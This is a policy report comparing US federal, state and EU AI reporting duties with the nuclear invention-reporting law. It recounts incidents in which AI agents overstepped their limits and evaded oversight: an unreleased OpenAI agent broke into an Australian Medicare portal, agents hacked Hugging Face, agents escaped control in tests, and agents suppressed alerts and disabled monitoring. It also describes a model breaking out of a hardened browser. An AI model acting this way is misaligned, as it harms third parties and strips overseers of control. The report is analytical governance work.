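### The Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the government make sure that American industry can supply the military. To carry out the Act, the President may require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what industry can contribute to national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts these studies, usually by sending companies a survey.

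When BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, it explained why AI belonged in such a study. Arms makers were already building AI into aircraft and intelligence equipment, so officials needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, because adversaries might use the models to develop weapons and the defense industry would have to be ready.

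The argument about adversaries fits the Act least well. Testing whether a chatbot helps terrorists make a pathogen reveals something about public safety, but not much about the supply of military goods. BIS answered that the results would show whether the defense industry needed more investment. A company that did not want to report could have challenged this reasoning in court.

Biden could impose the duty under the Act without waiting for Congress, so the next president could also remove it alone. The duty on nuclear inventors has lasted since 1946 partly because only Congress can repeal it.

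### The proposed rule

BIS sent its first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have replaced this single survey with regular reports.

Companies would have emailed BIS a notice on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 if they were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, were acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have asked about the topics in the 2023 order and anything else bearing on safety or national security. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer.

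A company that decided on May 1, 2025 to begin a qualifying run in September would have had to notify BIS by July 15. If BIS had sent questions on August 1, the company would have had to answer by August 31, before the run began. But a company that decided on July 20 to start a run on August 1 would not have had to notify BIS until October 15, almost eleven weeks into the run. The fixed dates made compliance simple, but some notices would have come late.

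A company that stopped such work had to confirm this to BIS for seven more quarters. An inventor under section 151(c) reports once and never has to update the report.

BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Split equally among fifteen companies, that is about 333 hours each, a small burden for businesses of that size. The rule also applied to individuals, but few could pay for a run this large. A company would easily have known that the duty applied to it, unlike the maker of a better vacuum pump.

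The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. This is somewhat stricter than section 151(e), which lets DOE decide that "special circumstances" justify a disclosure. BIS still called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, also recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and outsiders to report, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. Under both the proposal and the nuclear duty, the government depends on the party with the most to lose from disclosure. Voluntary reporting would have reduced this dependence, because an engineer who thought a company's answers were misleading could have told BIS directly.

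### What became of the rule

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized the proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148.

The department's spring 2025 agenda, reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage. The department had probably just not removed it yet, because the rule was meant to carry out an order that no longer existed. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule or announced a withdrawal. A later president could order new surveys without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

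### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would put the government's main AI testing program in DOE. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. DOE was a natural choice because it already protects nuclear weapons secrets and the 2023 order had told it to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

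The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and a company is covered as soon as it takes steps to begin the training run. These developers would have to take part in the program and give DOE whatever it requested to carry out the testing. DOE could request, among other things, the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about how the company built it.

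A nuclear inventor sends DOE only a description of the invention, but a developer that hands over its weights gives DOE the model itself, and anyone who copies the weights can run it. The bill still has no counterpart to section 151(e), which requires DOE to keep invention reports confidential. It provides for classified testing, and general laws against disclosing trade secrets would still apply, but a company could reasonably want more protection before handing over its most valuable property.

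The bill would also prohibit developers from releasing a covered system, including as open-source software, unless they had complied. Anyone who broke either rule would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The ordinary maximum fine under the Atomic Energy Act for failing to report an invention is $5,000, and prosecutors must show that the failure was willful. The Senate bill does not mention willfulness. If DOE requested a model's weights and the company withheld them for thirty days, the fine would be at least $30 million. However, the bill sets no deadline for answering a request, so it is unclear when the thirty days would begin.

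The bill also sets no date by which a developer must tell DOE that it exists. The duty to "participate" might cover this, but developers must hand over materials only when DOE asks. The program would work well for famous companies, but DOE could overlook a new developer, much as the AEC could overlook an inventor who had never applied for access to its secrets.

The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, deception of a model's operators and threats to critical infrastructure. Developers would not have to report these incidents. DOE would test models to estimate how likely such incidents were, and the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalization.

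Under the Senate bill, DOE could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The 2023 order let the Commerce Department change its thresholds itself. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer operations, the bill's definition would probably take longer to update.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill provides no new money. It calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because DOE could penalize companies for withholding information even though it would have no formal power to regulate them. The ban on release supports this view, since DOE could not reject a model as dangerous but could keep a developer from releasing it by asking for more information.

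The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no further action by June 2026. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office contains a title with almost the same headings as S. 2938, including an obligation to participate and an evaluation program.

### Voluntary review since June 2026

The Trump administration has preferred to ask for access. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies were to develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the result would determine whether the order covered the model. Because the test is secret, a company may not be able to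 tell in advance whether its model will be covered.

The Congressional Research Service sees several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many companies' models would make federal systems an attractive target for attackers. That concern is even stronger for the Senate bill, under which DOE could hold the weights themselves.

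The research service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration was evidently willing to compel a developer in that case, though it had made reviews voluntary.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways for a company to supervise itself, and none is a report to the government. The accord is voluntary, so officials could not penalize a signatory that ignored it.

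### The bills of 2026

In Congress, the most ambitious early proposal of the year was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of leading developers twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. The suspension was the obvious difficulty, because states had begun to pass their own reporting laws.

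Three weeks later, on June 25, a House member introduced a bill that comes closer to the nuclear model. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes it as requiring developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, though its headline refers to dangerous activity. The difference matters because a developer can discover a capability in a test before anything has gone wrong, as an inventor can recognize a nuclear use on paper, whereas an activity is something the model has already done.

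Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would place heavier requirements on larger developers, including independent audits and a duty to report serious safety incidents.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit systems able to destroy humanity or escape its control. Companies would need government authorization to develop other advanced models, and some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This is more like licensing reactors than reporting inventions, because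 the government would learn of a project when its developer applied for permission to begin.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make reviews before release compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so they would avoid the open-ended wait that inventors can face when DOE reviews a patent application.

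Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would rely on outside evaluators instead. Under the draft, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. The evaluators would have to tell the department of any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, and developers would report major safety incidents themselves.

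According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's plan would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since its draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only through a federal judge. But the evaluators' duty would improve on the nuclear law, because someone other than the developer would have to report.

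These bills have moved slowly. None of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still unfinished when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for safety rules on the most advanced models, but considers the timing uncertain because Trump remains president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

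### What would start the duty

| Measure | Trigger | What the government would get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal | Size of a training run or computing cluster, including planned ones | Answers on training, security and test results | Order revoked; rule apparently never made final |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Size of a training run | Code, data and weights on request | No known action since referral to committee |
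| Executive Order 14409 | Measured cyber capability | Up to 30 days' access | Voluntary |
| White House accord | None | No required report | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Being a leading developer | Audits twice a year | Draft |
| House bill of June 25 | Dangerous capability | Report on the capability | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident, for developers above a set size | Incident report | Introduced |
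| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Plan to develop an advanced model | Request for authorization | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a covered model | Access to the model, test results and plans | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Incident, or an evaluator's finding of imminent risk | Incident report or warning within 72 hours | Private draft |

The size of a training run is the easiest reporting trigger to apply, because a company knows its computing budget before it starts and officials can check the figure against the machines it used. But size is a poor guide to danger, and the 2023 order allowed for this by setting a separate threshold for biological models. A trigger based on capability addresses the danger more directly, but it depends on testing, and a developer can avoid learning what its model can do by not testing it. The nuclear law deals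 with a similar problem by starting the inventor's 180 days when there is first "reason to believe" an invention is useful. An incident is often easier to recognize than a capability, but a report triggered by an incident may come after the harm has happened.

None of these measures clearly requires developers to report when a model makes a discovery. If a model devised a cheaper way to enrich uranium, its developer might report the model's size, or its score on a test of nuclear knowledge, without mentioning the method. The June 25 bill might cover the discovery as evidence of a dangerous capability. Otherwise the government would have to rely on section 151(c), under which it is unclear whether the developer, the user or nobody made the invention.

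## AI reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report to state officials. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires reports from companies that put large models on the European market. The state laws mainly require reports after a serious incident, while the EU also requires notice when a model passes a certain size.

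### Which developers the states cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure. The count includes later rounds of training, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must file additional reports.

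New York uses the same thresholds in the final version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which closely resembles the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

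New York also requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027 with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state will therefore have a list of the companies that must report to it, while DOE has no comparable list of inventors.

### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

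- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Providing information that is already available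 elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

Under these definitions, a developer would not have to tell California if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt. It would probably not have to report a model's cyberattack that cost victims $200 million. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

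New York's definition, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets it out, has almost the same wording for loss of control and deception.

### Deadlines and contents

California requires frontier AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

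New York and Illinois set a shorter main deadline of 72 hours. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened or has reasonable grounds to believe so, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This resembles the "reason to believe" test for nuclear inventions. A company with such grounds cannot wait until an investigation has removed all doubt, as it might try to do under California's law, which uses the word "discovering". In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the company learns of the incident, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. Illinois developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

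An incident report can be very short. In California it includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items. Neither list includes the date the company found out, so officials cannot tell from the report whether it is late. An invention report under section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act does not have to include that date either, but it must contain a complete description of the invention.

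Members of the public can also report incidents to the California and New York offices. A security researcher who saw a model attacking a website could report it directly, without having to persuade the developer to do so.

### Reports before an incident

Large developers must also report regularly on the risks of using their own models internally. In California, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. New York requires the summaries quarterly, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois.

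An internal model can be dangerous long before customers can use it, and these summaries are the only regular reports to the states that cover that period. The company decides what each risk assessment covers, writes it and summarizes its conclusions. The summary need not explain how the model works.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their published safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. An auditor might find an incident that the company had failed to report.

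### Confidentiality, employees and penalties

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to internal-use reports to staff who need them. The office or the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymous totals, while DOE has no such duty for invention reports.

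New York's office may also share the information it receives with other authorities, and will publish an annual summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Illinois exempts some incident reports from public disclosure and requires officials to publish anonymized information starting in 2028 (Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026)).

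SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

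In California, an engineer who trains models but has no safety role would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Illinois also protects employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's general labor law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial public danger, and the state's RAISE Act does not seem to add special protection.

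California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large developers. Unlike prosecutors under the Atomic Energy Act, the attorney general need not show that a failure to report was willful. New York and Illinois set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

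### The European Union

The EU Act creates two reporting duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training finishes. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test.

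The provider must also report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than the American one because one death or serious injury is enough.

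The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drew up in 2025 and OpenAI signed, does. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response, and the company must update it until the matter is resolved. The code is voluntary, so missing a deadline is not in itself an offense, but it would be hard to believe a company that missed one and claimed to have acted without undue delay.

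Officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential information private. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects workers and contractors in any job who report breaches of the Act. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Act and code |
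|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same, or reasonable belief that one occurred | Critical safety incident | Model passes size test; serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | Two weeks for size; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
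| Contents | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use | Same | Modeled on California's | Proof of meeting the test; detailed incident report |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | May go to other agencies; annual summary | Some reports exempt from disclosure | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Employees | Special protection for safety staff | General labor law | Special protection | General whistleblower directive |
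| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent, an AI system that can act by itself, to research medical spending. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the Australian government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, on June 18 in California (early on June 19 in Australia).

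The agent got the portal's server to run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

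In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later found the Medicare breach while reviewing old agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

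Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. "Our response here was not good enough," he said (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

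#### Would the company have had to report it?

Of the three American laws, only California's was in force, and it probably did not require a report. The agent did not take any model weights or injure anyone, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident fits a little better because the agent got around security controls, but the definition covers only deception of the developer, and those controls belonged to the Australian government.

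The New York and Illinois laws would probably have produced the same result had they been in force. However, New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover an unreleased model that ran entirely on computers elsewhere.

In the EU, a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the code would be the closest match, but Services Australia had rated the impact of this one low. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat the life cycle of the largest models as starting with the main training run, so it is unclear whether a test of an unreleased model would be exempt.

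If every law had been in force and the breach had counted as an incident under each, the deadlines would have been as follows, taking August 12 as the day OpenAI learned of it.

| Law | What starts the period | Last day to report | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Determining that an incident occurred, or reasonable belief | August 15 | 26 |
| Illinois | Learning of the incident | August 15 | 26 |
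| EU code | Learning that the model was involved | August 17 | 24 |
| California | Discovering the incident | August 27 | 14 |

OpenAI would have missed all four deadlines. Some may have been earlier, because August 12 is only the date by which the team had written the breach down. Officials in New York could argue that the company had reasonable grounds on June 18, since its own records included what the agent had done, which would put the deadline at June 21. That argument is weak if no employee had looked at the records, and it would penalize the companies that keep the best ones. But if the period starts only when somebody looks at the records, a developer can avoid the duty to report by not monitoring its models. None of the three state definitions of an incident removes that incentive.

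Even if OpenAI had reported to California on time, the report might not have helped Australia, and the portal could have stayed online. California's law names several bodies with which the state may share incident reports, none of them a foreign government. Its emergency rule requires a developer to contact an authority with jurisdiction over the incident, but only if someone's life or health is at imminent risk.

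According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI has since reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, which would have met every deadline in the table. Kwon told the hearing that the company would support mandatory disclosure, which Australia is considering for AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

### A new technique that has harmed nobody

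None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report a new technique that has caused no harm and is not yet in a released model. The states require incident reports only for events involving harm or deception, so a laboratory discovery alone would not have to be reported as an incident.

If a large developer in California judged that the technique increased the catastrophic risk of an internal model, it would have to include that judgment in its next summary. The developer could state that the risk had risen without explaining why. A developer that had not assessed the technique would have nothing to summarize, although its framework must cover risks from internal use. A developer that released a model using the technique would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it could remove trade secrets from the published summary.

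Suppose researchers discover on January 11, 2027 how to train an equally capable model with a fifth of the usual computing power. Their company decides the same day to train one with 4 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁶. The discovery therefore puts the new model below the threshold in all three states. If the company has no other frontier model, it does not have to report anything to those states. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

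This model would still meet the EU threshold. If the company planned to sell it in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by January 25. The notice would give the amount of computing power but would not have to mention the technique. Once the model was on the market, the AI Office could demand technical documentation, including the model's design and training methods. Of the duties in these laws, this comes closest to the complete description that section 151(c) requires of an inventor, but the company would have to supply the documentation only on request.

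An employee could report the technique voluntarily. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety staff who reasonably believed that the company's work posed a specific and substantial danger. It might not protect the researcher who made the discovery and understood it best.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in the first major state case over the breaches. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, under laws much older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also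 cites the Australian incidents.

The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests. Most of these would be hard to fit into the definition of a critical safety incident, which may be one reason the state relied on older law. Under that law, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count far more if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation.

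SB 53 also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, so he may have a claim under the statute even without a reportable incident. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That behavior comes closer to the fourth kind of incident than the Medicare breach does. Since reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company filed one.

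The state has had trouble getting information by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, and his complaint says the company answered with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

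OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach closely fits that description. But monitoring would alert only the company, which would not have to report such a breach unless the state also widened its definition of an incident.

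California does not seem to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by December 2026. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but neither New York nor Illinois can enforce its law before January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but it is unclear whether it has opened any case over a late or missing report.

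## GPT-6 Astra under a duty modelled on the nuclear law

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company confirmed this on September 1 and began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. If Congress had simply added AI capabilities to section 151(c) of the Atomic Energy Act, OpenAI would have had 180 days from August 7 to report, which would have put the deadline at February 3, 2027, five months after the release began.

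An AI version of the duty would need a much shorter deadline. It would also have to settle who must report, what they must report and how certain they must be.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. The top level in cybersecurity is Critical, and the level below it is High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

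- it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, says the company had tested Astra "over the past few days" and concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. That puts the conclusion on August 6, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to August 7.

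The first announcement contained no test scores. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to test the model with government agencies. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July. It restarted a large training run on August 28.

OpenAI gave its evidence on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke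 out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

The government could also have learned about Astra through OpenAI's voluntary testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. By September 2025, CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)). Astra is an easy case because its developer published the finding within a day and already worked with official testers. A duty too slow for Astra would also be too slow for a developer that kept quiet.

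### Proposals to report capabilities or restrict research

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes one government office to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies best able to respond. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker before telling the public. The office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. The paper recommends deadlines but doesn't choose one, though it cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

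Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill of June 25, 2026, would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to tell the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers would have to report stolen weights, attempts to evade human control and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The department would notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

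Three bills or drafts that members of Congress put forward by early December would go beyond reporting. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations to check models. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

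Other proposals concern the research itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask which legal precedents could help keep dangerous training methods secret, and list the Invention Secrecy Act and the "born secret" rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that Congress could, within constitutional limits, authorize agencies to classify sensitive AI research even when it is done outside government. Such a rule would need some duty to report, because officials cannot classify work they don't know about.

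The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would restrict research that materially advances the development of AI far more capable than people. This includes research on methods that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, or that would let developers train across scattered sites that inspectors might miss. An international body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited, which they would ban.

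Article IX of the draft contains a counterpart to section 151(c). It would require each country to set up "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" and share the reports with the international body. It sets no deadline and does not specify what a report must contain. A later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), studies how to check compliance with such a ban but takes no position on which research should be forbidden. Anyone drafting a duty to report would have to define which research it covers, so that researchers know whether it applies to them.

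### An AI version of section 151(c)

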